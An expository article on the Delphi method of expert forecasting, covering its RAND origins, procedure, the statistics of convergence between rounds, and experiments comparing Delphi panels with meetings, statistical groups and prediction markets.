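# Delphi panels across disciplines in technology foresight and AI futures

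## What a Delphi study is and how the first one ran

The Delphi method collects and combines the judgments of experts who do not meet. Each panelist answers a questionnaire privately. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and each panelist may revise their answers. One pass of the questionnaire with its feedback is a round, and a study usually has at least two. The organisers take the median of the final answers, or some other average, as the group's judgment.

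Logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces its history to their experiments. The name refers to the oracle at Delphi, where, according to *The Delphi Technique*, the ancient Greeks asked the god Apollo for advice on politics and the unknown. Organisers use the method when data and statistical models don't tell them enough. It was therefore adopted early in technology foresight, which tries to predict, years or decades ahead, which technologies will arrive and how they will affect society. Researchers now also use it to judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could match people across most intellectual work.

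Panels on such subjects usually draw on several disciplines, and the panelists' answers generally move closer together from one round to the next. The panelists may have learned from one another, or they may have given way to the majority, in which case the narrower spread hides remaining differences between disciplines. Much of the research on Delphi is about which of these happens, and when.

### The faults of meetings and the features of Delphi

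*Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) starts from the observation that several equally competent advisers will probably disagree when asked for an opinion. A decision-maker can then choose one adviser, which leaves the disagreement unresolved, or convene a committee. Dalkey, one of the method's developers at RAND, thought committees had well-documented faults, and he matched each fault to a feature of Delphi.

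He considered the influence of dominant speakers the best-established fault of committees. A committee's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and the studies he relied on had found no significant correlation between members' influence on the group and their competence in the problem. Delphi panelists therefore answer anonymously. They write their answers separately and do not learn who gave which estimate, so rank and eloquence count for less.

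Meetings also produce a lot of irrelevant or repetitive talk, which Dalkey called noise. Delphi replaces this talk with controlled feedback, in which the organisers collect the answers, condense them and decide what goes back to the panel. This gives the organisers considerable power. *The Delphi method*, a page in OTexts' forecasting textbook, describes this as an advantage, since the facilitator can direct the experts' attention to outlying answers and the reasons for them. But careless organisers could also drop an argument they didn't understand, and no panelist could see that it was missing.

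Finally, committees encourage compromise because they must produce a single view. A Delphi panel does not need to compromise, since the organisers can take the median of any set of answers, however far apart. Dalkey stressed that the method made no particular attempt at unanimity and that opinions normally still differed in the last round.

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001), a review that derives working rules from earlier studies, adds iteration to these features, which means repeating the questionnaire. People tend to defend a position they have taken aloud, but they can change a number they have only written on a private form without losing face.

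The design may not remove the pressure to agree. A panelist who reads that the median answer is 2040 knows where the majority stands, even without knowing who belongs to it. Rowe and Wright warn that feedback consisting only of averages may encourage the group pressure that Delphi was meant to prevent. The founders' own statements of purpose also differ. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group, but four years later Dalkey was presenting lasting disagreement as unremarkable. Organisers who follow the earlier statement will be inclined to treat a wide final spread as a failure.

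### The steps of a study

Brown (1968), a RAND colleague of theirs, wrote one of the clearest early descriptions of the procedure. *Delphi Process* follows a single question, what the world population would be in the year 2000, through four rounds. Brown simplified the question from a long-range forecasting study that RAND carried out in 1964.

The organisers begin by choosing the panel. Brown called this an intricate problem even when the kind of expertise needed is clear, because the possible signs of an expert (standing among peers, years of experience, access to information, self-rated competence) may identify different people. For the population question, she suggested specialists in sociology, demography and population growth. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 panelists, but acknowledge that there is no firm rule and that published studies sometimes use hundreds.

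In the classical form of the method, the first round is open. Panelists name the issues they think are important, and the organisers combine these into a questionnaire. The engineering company TRW did roughly this in the 1960s. It asked 27 of its technologists to list technical events likely to happen within 20 years, compiled the lists, and returned the whole document for each person to edit within his own field. Brown reports that this produced about 400 events with predicted dates. Most organisers now skip the open round and write the questions themselves. This saves everyone work, but panelists may then spend the rest of the study answering questions they consider unbalanced or irrelevant.

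In the first numerical round of Brown's example, each panelist writes down an estimate of the population in 2000. Panelists also look through all the questions to see where they are relatively strong, then rate their own competence on this one from 1 (most competent) to 4. The organisers then calculate the median and interquartile range of the estimates and send them back to the panel.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. The interquartile range is the span that holds the middle half of them. Suppose that seven panelists estimate the year in which some new technology will come into common use (the numbers are invented):

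| Panelist | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2036 | 2040 | 2048 | 2090 |
| Second answer | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 | 2038 | 2042 | 2090 |

The median of the first answers is 2036, since three panelists gave an earlier year and three a later one. The interquartile range runs from 2032, the middle of the three lower answers, to 2048, the middle of the three upper ones, a span of 16 years. Other conventions give slightly different endpoints for small sets. The mean is about 2044, later than five of the seven answers, because the single answer of 2090 raises it. The median would still be 2036 if G had written 2050 or 2900. Dalkey reported that, of the indices RAND had tried, the median had proved the most useful for numerical estimates.

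In the second round the panelists see these figures and may change their answers. A, B, E and F move towards the middle. The median is still 2036, but the interquartile range shrinks to 2034–2042, half its former width. G doesn't move, and neither figure shows G's answer. If the technology did arrive around 2090, the median would be just as wrong as before the feedback, but the panel would have looked twice as sure of it.

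The numbers alone do not show why panelists hold their views, so the organisers ask for reasons. In Brown's version, they ask all panelists in the second round. More commonly, they ask only those whose answers lie outside the interquartile range, in this case A and G. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), RAND's Olaf Helmer, writing under his full surname, summarised the procedure as inviting these respondents to defend or re-evaluate their answers. This rule saves effort and brings out unusual arguments, but it also makes dissent more work than agreement, since a panelist whose answer moves into the middle half does not have to explain it. Rowe and Wright tentatively prefer to collect a written reason, or rationale, from every panelist, partly because people may give the same number for quite different reasons.

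Brown's panelists with low population estimates cited birth control, prosperity, better education in developing countries, and losses from war and disease. Those with high estimates expected medicine to lower death rates, agriculture to improve, birth control to meet resistance, and a centralised world government to distribute food and shelter efficiently. In the third round the organisers returned these reasons with the new median and range, and asked the panelists which arguments they found unconvincing and why. The discussion then turned to the components of the estimate. Panelists thought the death rate would fall from 19 per thousand to between 10 and 17, and the birth rate from 36 to between 15 and 26.

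The fourth questionnaire presented the counter-arguments and described the majority and minority opinions on the two rates. Each panelist weighed them, gave a final estimate and could also revise the competence rating. The median of these final estimates became the group's answer. A careful final report would also give the remaining spread and the surviving arguments, because the median alone doesn't show whether the panel was nearly unanimous or deeply split.

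Organisers can add to this basic pattern. Brown suggested letting panelists propose subsidiary questions, such as how large the population is now or how much it has grown over the last 50 years, and having a "resource analyst" look up the answers and circulate them with their source. This gives the panel new facts, which a median alone cannot do, but she thought it might become cumbersome in a study with many questions.

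### The bomb-requirement experiment

The study that introduced the Delphi method dealt with nuclear strategy. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Helmer, a mathematician who had emigrated from Germany, built on a 1949 RAND analysis of how well experts predict social and technological events. He and Dalkey then tried a questionnaire procedure on a nuclear strategy problem. RAND's internal report of November 1951, *The Use of Experts for the Estimation of Bombing Requirements*, stayed secret for about ten years. In 1963 Dalkey and Helmer published *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, which RAND describes as "an unrestricted abridgement and revision" of the report. RAND adds that the experiment belonged to a series known internally as "Project Delphi".

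The panel had to select the best system of American industrial targets for an imagined Soviet attacker and estimate how many atomic bombs the attacker would need to reduce munitions output by a prescribed amount. Even this first panel mixed disciplines. Its seven members were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability (how much damage plants and buildings can withstand), a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

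Brown describes five questionnaires, given about a week apart. After the first, the organisers interviewed each expert and asked him to explain the reasoning behind his number and break it down by industry. After the third, they held more interviews to clear up ambiguities. This divided a total such as "300 bombs" into smaller judgments about which industries to hit and how many bombs each would require, which were easier to examine. The experts were anonymous to one another but not to the organisers.

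The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, according to heise online, a ratio of a hundred to one. Accounts differ on how close the estimates were by the end. Brown puts the final ratio of largest to smallest at about three to one, while heise online reports a final range of 167 to 360 bombs, which is nearer to two to one. Either way, almost all of the initial disagreement about the number had disappeared within five questionnaires.

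The convergence is impressive, but it doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, and nobody could check them against a true answer. The experiment also had one panel and no comparison group, so it cannot show how far the estimates would have moved if the experts had reconsidered them on their own. Dalkey conceded in 1967 that RAND could not yet say how much of the convergence in its Delphi exercises came from social pressure, how much from rethinking the problem and how much from information in the feedback. By then, RAND had begun to investigate this through experiments with control groups and questions whose answers could be checked.

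Brown also reports that the experts' choices of targets were "quite distinct", with only the steel industry common to all of them. The seven experts' estimates of the number of bombs came fairly close to one another, but she reports no similar convergence on the targets. Anyone who read only the final range of estimates would have thought the panel agreed more than it did.

Dalkey thought much of the exercise's value lay in what it produced besides the estimate. He wrote that one of its best by-products was the skeleton of a model of strategic bombing, which later grew into a much more detailed one. He considered Delphi one of the most efficient procedures he knew for uncovering the implicit models behind expert opinion. The interviews probably helped a great deal with this, but few later studies have included anything like them.

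### Why foresight panels mix disciplines

Brown's population example shows why a single discipline is seldom enough. A demographer can project birth rates, but the estimate also depended on crop yields, developments in medicine and the prospects for world government, about which a demographer has no special knowledge. Rowe and Wright accordingly advise organisers to choose experts from varied fields whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem. People with different training are also less likely to err in the same direction, though organisers can rarely verify this for a particular panel.

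Helmer had another reason for bringing specialists out of their own fields. In his 1967 paper *Analysis of the Future: The Delphi Method*, quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, he argued that playing against an intelligent opponent in a simulated conflict makes even a narrow specialist consider many aspects of the situation that would normally influence him less. A good set of written rationales might have a similar but slower effect on a Delphi panelist.

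Mixing disciplines on a panel has drawbacks. Dalkey pointed out that a group has at least as much information as any one of its members, but also at least as much misinformation, which he said people usually overlook. Panellists from different fields may also read the same question differently. Suppose a questionnaire asks when trucks will be "automated". An engineer may answer with the year in which a truck can drive itself, an economist with the year in which most haulage firms will have bought one, and a lawyer with the year in which the law will permit it. Their dates may be decades apart even though they don't disagree about anything. If feedback then leads them to compromise on a date in the middle, that date won't answer the question any of them had in mind. Rowe and Wright's advice to give short, precise definitions is useful for any panel and close to necessary for a mixed one.

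Disciplines also differ in what they accept as evidence. One panelist extends a historical trend, another reasons from the physical limits of a design, and a third looks for a similar past case. Each may find the others' rationales unconvincing, particularly when the organisers have cut each one to a line. In the bombing study, the interviewers could ask an expert to rebuild his argument step by step, but a panelist who reads "costs will continue to fall" in a summary can't ask what the claim is based on.

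On a mixed panel, nearly everyone is a layman for part of the questionnaire. Rowe and Wright observe that people with little knowledge of a subject have no strong reason to keep their first estimate, so they tend to move towards the average in the feedback. This helps if the average comes from people who know better, but not if it comes from others who were also guessing. Rowe and Wright cite a 1971 study in which Jolson and Rossow put factual questions to one panel of computing staff and another of naval personnel. Accuracy rose over the rounds when the questions fell within the panelists' own field and declined when they did not. Rowe and Wright call the evidence that expertise matters slight, but it fits their account of who changes their estimates and why.

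The summary figures can hide a split between disciplines. If three engineers expect a technology in 2030, 2031 and 2032, and three social scientists expect it in 2058, 2059 and 2060, the median is 2045, halfway between the two middle answers, although nobody on the panel considers that year likely. The interquartile range is 2031 to 2059. A panel whose answers are more evenly spread, at 2030, 2031, 2040, 2050, 2059 and 2060, has the same median and interquartile range, so the organisers would send both panels the same feedback. Only the individual answers, sorted by discipline, would show that the first panel contains two groups with a serious disagreement to explore.

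### Policy Delphi and real-time Delphi

Some Delphi questions have no correct answer for the panel's median to approach. In 1966 a multidisciplinary group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a panel judge nearly a hundred proposed innovations in American education. In the last round, the group asked each panelist to divide an imaginary budget of ten billion dollars among the innovations. Brown notes that the panelists found the choices difficult, though they knew the field and were used to making decisions. Such allocations depend on both what people value and what they expect to happen, and an average of the budgets would not show which of the two had caused the panelists to disagree.

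Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi for such cases in 1970. It keeps the anonymous questionnaires and the feedback, but the organisers use them to set out the strongest opposing positions on an issue and the reasons for each. A study can succeed by showing a decision-maker exactly where and why informed people disagree, since agreement is not the aim.

Real-time Delphi is an online variant without fixed rounds. Panelists log in when they like, and the summary of the group's answers updates as people respond. Brown foresaw something close to it in 1968. RAND was already running small experiments on typewriter consoles connected to a shared computer, and she expected that within a few years each expert could have his own console.

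## Why feedback between rounds might help a group estimate, or harm it

The average of several independent answers is usually more accurate than a typical single answer, even if the panelists never learn what the others think. A second round is worthwhile only if it improves on that average. Whether it does depends on what kind of error the first answers contain and on who changes their mind.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

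Suppose that n panelists estimate a quantity whose true value is T. Each answer is T plus a bias b that the whole panel shares, plus a personal error. The personal errors average zero and have variance σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and ρ is the correlation between the personal errors of any two panelists. If m is the mean of the answers, its expected squared error is

E[(m − T)²] = b² + (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

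where E stands for the average over many panels of the same kind. When the personal errors are independent, ρ is zero and the second term is simply σ²/n, so a panel of ten has a tenth of the variance of a single expert. When the errors are correlated, perhaps because the panelists have read the same reports, this term shrinks more slowly and never falls below ρσ². The bias term does not contain n, so adding panelists leaves it as it was.

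The table below gives the expected squared error for a shared bias of five years and personal errors with a standard deviation of ten years (σ² = 100).

| Panelists | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 10 | 35 | 62 |
| 100 | 26 | 55.7 |

If panelists' errors are independent, nearly all the error left in a panel of 100 is bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from ten panelists to 100 reduces the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) only from 7.9 to 7.5 years.

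Members of one discipline probably share both kinds of error, because they learned from the same textbook cases, use the same data and tend to leave out the same things. Engineers who predict a technology's arrival from the progress of its prototypes may all overlook the time it takes to get permits and finance. Economists who extend the adoption curves of earlier technologies may all miss a sudden fall in cost. If the engineers on a panel are on average eight years too early and the economists four years too late, the panel's mean is two years too early with equal numbers of each, and four years too early with six engineers and three economists. Mixing disciplines doesn't help if they err by the same amount in the same direction.

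The formula concerns averages over many panels, but Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method* that in every panel the median is at least as close to the truth as half of the answers are. If the truth lies above the median, for example, every answer below the median is further off. Dalkey called this a very weak statement. It compares the median with a panelist picked at random, and a panel may well include someone who does much better.

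He also found signs of a bias that averaging had not removed. In RAND's 1968 experiments, students estimated figures of the kind found in almanacs. The medians of their first answers were further from the truth than random scatter around the right answer would explain. Asking for a single number may account for part of the excess error. When students gave ranges instead, their combined answers spread about three times as widely, and the errors were close to what chance would produce with that wider spread.

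### Who stays and who moves

The main theoretical argument for iteration is that the less accurate panelists are the ones who change their answers. Dalkey divided panelists into "holdouts", who gave the same answer in both rounds, and "swingers", who changed theirs. Most of his holdouts had answered close to the median in the first round. He assumed that holdouts are, on average, more accurate in the first round than the group as a whole, and that the swingers' average shifts towards the group's average.

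Under these assumptions, the group's mean improves. It lies between the mean of the people who stay and the mean of the people who move. When the movers revise towards the group's mean, they pull it towards the people who stayed, which by assumption is the direction of the truth. Suppose half of a panel stays at an average of 20 years and the other half starts at an average of 40, so the group's mean is 30. If the truth is 23 and the movers shift to 30, the group's mean falls to 25 and its error falls from 7 years to 2. If the truth is 40, the same revisions raise the error from 10 years to 15, because the people who stayed were the less accurate ones.

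In a later version of the theory, which Parenté and Anderson-Parenté gave in 1987, the more expert panelists keep their answers while the less expert move towards the group. The argument therefore assumes that keeping an answer is a sign of knowledge. In the RAND experiments, the students who kept their answers did tend to be more accurate. But the chance that a student would change an answer also rose almost in proportion to its distance from the median, at least until the answer was quite far out. The feedback gives a panelist near the median no reason to change, whether or not they know anything about the subject. Panelists may also keep their answers because they are overconfident or in a hurry.

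If the feedback consists of the mean, a little algebra gives the condition exactly. Let x be a panelist's first answer and a the fraction of the distance to the mean that the panelist then moves. Across the panel,

change in the mean = −Cov(a, x)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people with higher answers move by larger fractions. If everyone moves by the same fraction, the covariance is zero. The answers draw together, and the average panelist ends up closer to the truth, but the mean is exactly where it was. If people with late dates move by larger fractions than people with early dates, the mean becomes earlier, which is an improvement only if it was too late before. This helps to explain why Dalkey saw large gains in the scores of individual students and much smaller ones in those of the groups.

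The median is hard to shift because it changes only when some answers cross it, and attraction to the median cannot make anyone do that. Dalkey noted that if every panelist moved all the way to the median, they would agree completely and the median would stay the same. He compared the process to two forces, a strong pull towards the median and a weaker pull towards the truth. He supposed that the weaker pull came from information the panelists had not used in their first answers, though he could not say how the feedback brought it out.

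Part of Dalkey's evidence for this second force is weaker than he thought. The whole group was more accurate than the people who kept their answers in 94 cases in the first round and 125 in the second. Convergence alone can produce such a change, though Dalkey believed it could not. In the example above, the people who keep their answers are 3 years out in both rounds, while the group goes from 7 years out to 2. His better evidence is that, among answers equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to change more.

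### How a panel can converge on the wrong answer

Six engineers and three economists estimate how many years will pass before a technology is in common use. The engineers all say 10 and the economists all say 40, so the median is 10. At each of two revisions, everyone moves halfway towards the median. The engineers are already at the median, so only the economists change their estimates.

| | First answers | After one revision | After two revisions |
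|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Economists | 40 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Spread | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Mean | 20 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Error of the mean if the truth is 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Error of the mean if the truth is 40 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 |

If the engineers are right, iteration removes three-quarters of the mean's error. If the economists are right, iteration makes a bad estimate worse, and by the end no answer is near 40. The panel converges the same way in both cases, so convergence is not evidence of accuracy. The median stays at 10, so the revisions neither help nor harm it.

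The engineers keep their answers because they outnumber the economists, but this makes them look like the well-informed panelists in Dalkey's theory, who keep their answers while others move. With six economists and three engineers, the median would be 40, the engineers would move to 32.5, and the economists would look like the well-informed ones, even though nobody's knowledge had changed.

A panel can also converge without anyone changing an answer. Linstone and Turoff (1975), editors of an early Delphi handbook, warn that when organisers ignore disagreements, discouraged dissenters drop out and leave an "artificial consensus". If the three economists stopped replying after the first round, the spread would fall to zero at once.

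In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reports that opinions converged markedly in most cases, so organisers should expect a narrower spread whether or not the group is right. Agreement in the first round is more informative, because the panelists have not yet seen one another's answers. In the almanac experiments, a narrower first-round spread was associated with a smaller average error, though the correlation across individual questions was only 0.26. After feedback, errors were larger relative to the spread, and Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". Feedback also makes the answers depend on one another, so organisers can't estimate the group's likely error by dividing the final spread by the number of panelists.

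Dalkey suggested reducing the median's influence by telling each panelist only where their own answer ranked in the group. Panelists would still have a reason to reconsider, but no figure to move toward. He also thought organisers might do better to skip the second round on questions where the first answers were already accurate, if they could identify those questions, because any change to a very good estimate is likely to make it worse.

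Organisers want feedback to change opinions for the better, which Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) call "virtuous opinion change" in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*. On a mixed panel, sharing rationales seems the most promising way to achieve this. If the economists explain that 10 years leaves no time for permits and finance, the engineers can correct an omission that all the engineers had made. That reduces the bias b, which recruiting more engineers could not do. RAND's first trials of returning reasons to the panel showed no gain in accuracy, but the participants were students with little specialist knowledge to exchange.

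### Agreement as a test of truth

Organisers who treat agreement as the goal of a study also take a position on what makes a judgment worth believing. Mitroff and Turoff (1975), in *Philosophical and Methodological Foundations of Delphi*, examined this position using a scheme from the philosopher C. West Churchman. His book *The Design of Inquiring Systems* classifies methods of inquiry by what each accepts as a guarantee of truth and names them after philosophers.

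Mitroff and Turoff considered the original Delphi method a prime example of a Lockean system, in which people start from observations and accept a conclusion when enough competent observers agree on it. Delphi replaces the observations with experts' judgments and measures validity by the degree of consensus. In *Introduction*, a short preface to the handbook's philosophy chapters, Linstone and Turoff found this Lockean foundation in an early paper by Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, and considered it quite adequate for typical technological forecasting.

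Mitroff and Turoff worried more about its dangers. They argued that the judgments that survive a Delphi study may be compromises, and that the search for agreement can stifle conflict just when a group needs it. They recommended the Lockean approach for well-structured problems on which a strong common position already exists. In terms of the error formula, these are problems on which panelists differ mainly through independent personal errors, which does not describe a panel with a different bias in each discipline.

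A Leibnizian system deduces its conclusions from a formal model and relies on sound reasoning to guarantee them. The error formula is an example. It follows from its assumptions by algebra, but algebra can't determine the size of a real panel's shared bias. In 1975, Mitroff and Turoff doubted that people understood human judgment well enough to build a generally valid model of Delphi.

In a Kantian system, by contrast, the organisers look for several models of the problem, each with its own data, because what people observe depends on the theory they bring to it. Mitroff and Turoff thought this suited panels from several disciplines, where the problem is broader than any one member's knowledge. One of their examples was a study of the role in society of people with intellectual disabilities, to which educators, psychiatrists, parents and teachers could each contribute something valid. The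 organisers first had to collect these perspectives and find out whether they were parts of one problem or of several. Kantian organisers would ask the engineers and economists for the model behind each number. They might discover that, as with the automated trucks, the two groups had answered different questions. However, this approach is expensive, and the extra models would waste time on a simple question.

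Hegelian organisers deliberately create opposition. They find or construct two conflicting accounts, apply both to the same data and have supporters of each argue, hoping to expose assumptions that agreement had hidden. Mitroff and Turoff's main example is a company that Richard Mason studied in the 1960s, whose executives had split into two camps over a decision that might determine its survival. Mason set out the camps' assumptions side by side, then showed that every item in a set of the company's operating data was compatible with both camps' plans, so the executives had been arguing about the wrong thing. They then wrote a new plan together and felt that they had examined it better than usual, though this is only their own impression. Mitroff and Turoff conceded that the procedure does not guarantee the best solution.

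The policy Delphi is the closest Delphi equivalent. On a mixed panel, it would require panellists from each discipline to explain their assumptions fully enough for those from the other to criticise them, which is much more work than moving a number towards a median. It may also produce two well-argued dates instead of a single forecast, which is awkward for a decision-maker who has to set a budget.

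The last system is named after the American philosopher Edgar Singer and includes all the others. The inquirers study themselves as well as the problem, asking why they framed the question as they did and how their training shaped the answers. In a Singerian Delphi, the panelists would help design the study, so the engineers and economists could object to the wording before either group committed to a date. Mitroff and Turoff knew of no study that had tried this.

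## Experiments that compared Delphi groups with other groups

Researchers can test whether feedback makes a panel more accurate by asking questions whose answers they already know. They have compared Delphi groups with two cheaper alternatives, ordinary meetings and statistical groups. Members of a statistical group each answer once, alone, and the researchers average their answers. Delphi might outperform meetings but not statistical groups, so each comparison needs its own evidence.

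### RAND's experiments with students

The participants in RAND's 1968 almanac experiments were paid student volunteers, older undergraduates and graduates, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. Dalkey, who reported the experiments in 1969, wanted questions that the students knew something about but could not answer from memory, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. The summary of his report lists ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 members, but the main text lists 11 experiments and describes one with groups of five. In a standard session, a group answered 20 questions and received only the median and interquartile range as feedback.

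After feedback, the group's median was closer to the truth on 89 of the 220 questions, unchanged on 80 and further away on 51. Each of the 11 groups improved on at least as many questions as it got worse on, which would rarely happen by chance alone. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction*, published by RAND the previous year, had claimed that accuracy increased with iteration wherever anyone could check it. In this experiment, that was true only on average. Dalkey called the improvement "not particularly impressive".

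The largest gain came when 30 students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. The median of the middle estimates improved on ten questions and got worse on only one. RAND used no control group for this experiment, so the questions or the students may explain the difference.

People might answer a question better the second time even without feedback. RAND tested this in two experiments. In one, a group answered again after 24 hours without seeing anyone else's answers, while a control group received the usual feedback. In the other, students answered again after half an hour, also without feedback, and there was no control group. Both groups without feedback then received it before a third round.

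| Group | Answers compared with the previous round | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour group | Second, without feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 24-hour group | Third, after feedback | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Control group | Second, after feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Half-hour group | Second, without feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Half-hour group | Third, after feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Rethinking alone didn't help, as Dalkey concluded. Only the half-hour group improved after feedback, though he wrote that the same groups showed a definite improvement. With only 20 questions per group, these differences are too small to support firm conclusions.

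Rowe and Wright cite two later experiments from the 1980s, by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues, in which control groups answered again without feedback. The results suggest that feedback was superfluous or even harmful. Organisers therefore cannot assume that feedback is the reason a panel's last answers are better than its first.

### RAND's comparison with meetings

RAND's tests comparing Delphi with face-to-face discussion were smaller. In the first, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions in discussion and ten by questionnaire, with about two and a half hours for every five questions. The discussions were better organised than most committee meetings. The students picked a leader at random, listed everything relevant they knew, worked out several routes to an answer, compared the routes and tried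 to agree on a figure. In the questionnaire sessions, they sat in separate cubicles and went through four rounds.

The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the meeting's consensus on seven. If each method were equally likely to be more accurate on any question, the questionnaire would still come out ahead on at least 13 of 20 about 13 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that it is the better method. Dalkey reports that a comparison of ranks found a significant difference but an analysis of variance did not.

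In the second test, 23 students answered alone, answered again after feedback, then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. Feedback improved the median answer on eight questions and worsened it on four, while discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. These results are hard to compare because discussion came after feedback, which may already have corrected the easiest errors.

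Dalkey cites an experiment by Campbell, who asked graduate students, some with business experience, for short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Some teams used Delphi, while others could talk freely and use any method. The Delphi teams' forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices, and the other teams' were more accurate on two. Campbell then had the teams meet to discuss a few of the indices and agree on an answer for each. Discussion made seven of the Delphi teams' nine answers worse but improved six of the other teams' nine.

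Dalkey overstates these results when he says in his summary that discussion made group estimates less accurate more often than not. Discussion helped slightly more often than it hurt in his second test, and it helped the teams in Campbell's study that had not been through a Delphi exercise. His more modest conclusion elsewhere in the report, that discussion had shown no advantage over a statistical average of private answers, fits the data better.

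### The tally of 1999

Thirty years later, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments published since. Delphi groups did better than statistical groups in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked, they did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures.

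This tally gives small and large experiments the same weight and ignores the size of the difference. Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter names the studies behind the count, and the 12 wins over statistical groups look less decisive when examined individually. Only five reported a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may be separate analyses of the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that chance could explain. The remaining two found a gain only under certain conditions. Jolson and Rossow's panels improved only on questions in their own field. In the study by Parenté and colleagues, panelists became more accurate over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would happen. That study therefore counts as qualified support for Delphi in the tally, although it is also one of the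 two that cast doubt on feedback.

The two results against Delphi were fairly clear. Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that Delphi groups were less accurate in the end than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items. Boje and Murnighan's panels became less accurate over the rounds on three of four items. One of the ties is weak evidence either way, because Sniezek had given all the panelists the same information, so they had nothing to learn from one another.

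The comparison with meetings rests on fewer studies. Besides the five studies that favored Delphi, the one that favored meetings and the two ties, the 2001 chapter describes a 1975 study by Brockhoff with mixed results. Delphi groups were more accurate than meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. The forecasts may have been harder, but since Delphi studies are mostly about the future, this result is a reason not to assume that accuracy on almanac questions will carry over to them.

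Some of the chapter's practical advice also rests on these experiments. Brockhoff found no clear difference in accuracy between panels of five, seven, nine and 11 members, and Boje and Murnighan found none between groups of three, seven and 11. These experiments may have been too small to detect a difference. When Dalkey drew imaginary panels of different sizes from his students' answers, the average error of the median kept falling up to 29 members, the largest size he tried. In one study, estimates improved up to the fourth round, while in Brockhoff's they improved up to the third and then got worse. Rowe and Wright suggest three rounds as a rule, partly because panelists drop out after each round.

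The reviewers acknowledge that the research is thin. Delphi experimenters usually recruited students, asked them almanac questions and gave them only averages as feedback, so the reviewers think some of the procedures tested barely counted as Delphi. They compare this to racing dogs against cats with a Pekinese representing the dogs. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review in the journal, adds that the few validation studies often fail to describe the conditions that matter.

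### Four methods on the same questions

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested four methods on the same ten questions. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, nearly all with four to six members. Every answer was a percentage, and the students received an earlier figure as a starting point. For example, they were told that 4.1 percent of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000. The more accurate groups earned extra money, except in the prediction markets, where the more successful traders did.

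In the meetings, students discussed each question and settled on a group answer. In the nominal groups, they wrote down estimates alone, discussed them, and then gave final estimates alone. In the Delphi groups, students worked at separate computers for two rounds. Between rounds, each student saw everyone's estimates and confidence ranges, the mean, the median and any written comments. This was a fuller version of Delphi than most experimenters had used. In the prediction markets, students bought and sold contracts that paid out according to the true answer, and the last price served as the group's estimate.

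| Method | Mean error (percentage points) | Questions significantly more accurate than meetings | Questions significantly less accurate than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

Delphi's average error was 22 percent smaller than that of the meetings, but with 11 groups per method, the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Graefe and Armstrong had consulted eight specialists beforehand, most of them experienced with prediction markets. On average, the specialists had also put Delphi first and meetings last, but they had wrongly expected the markets to beat the nominal groups.

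Delphi was the only method that did significantly better over all ten questions than the average of its members' first estimates. The gain was modest, and it was significant on only three individual questions. The comparison is also flawed, because Graefe and Armstrong took the median of the Delphi groups' second answers but the mean of their first ones. Wild guesses affect the median less, so some of the gain may come from the switch to the median and not from the second round.

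The students' opinions of the methods did not match the methods' accuracy. They liked the nominal groups best. They rated Delphi highest for disagreement among members, but the Delphi students were the most confident in their group's results, so seeing how far apart the answers were evidently did not make them distrust the result. The students in the meetings thought they had cooperated well but were the least confident.

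Graefe and Armstrong also revised the 1999 tally by removing two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. This reduced Delphi's lead over meetings from 5–1 to 3–1, still with two ties. If Delphi made no difference and each decisive study were equally likely to favor either method, a lead at least that large would occur almost a third of the time. At least 12 wins out of 14, Delphi's score against statistical groups, would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation treats the studies as independent and ignores any tendency of journals to prefer positive results, so it makes both scores look stronger than they are.

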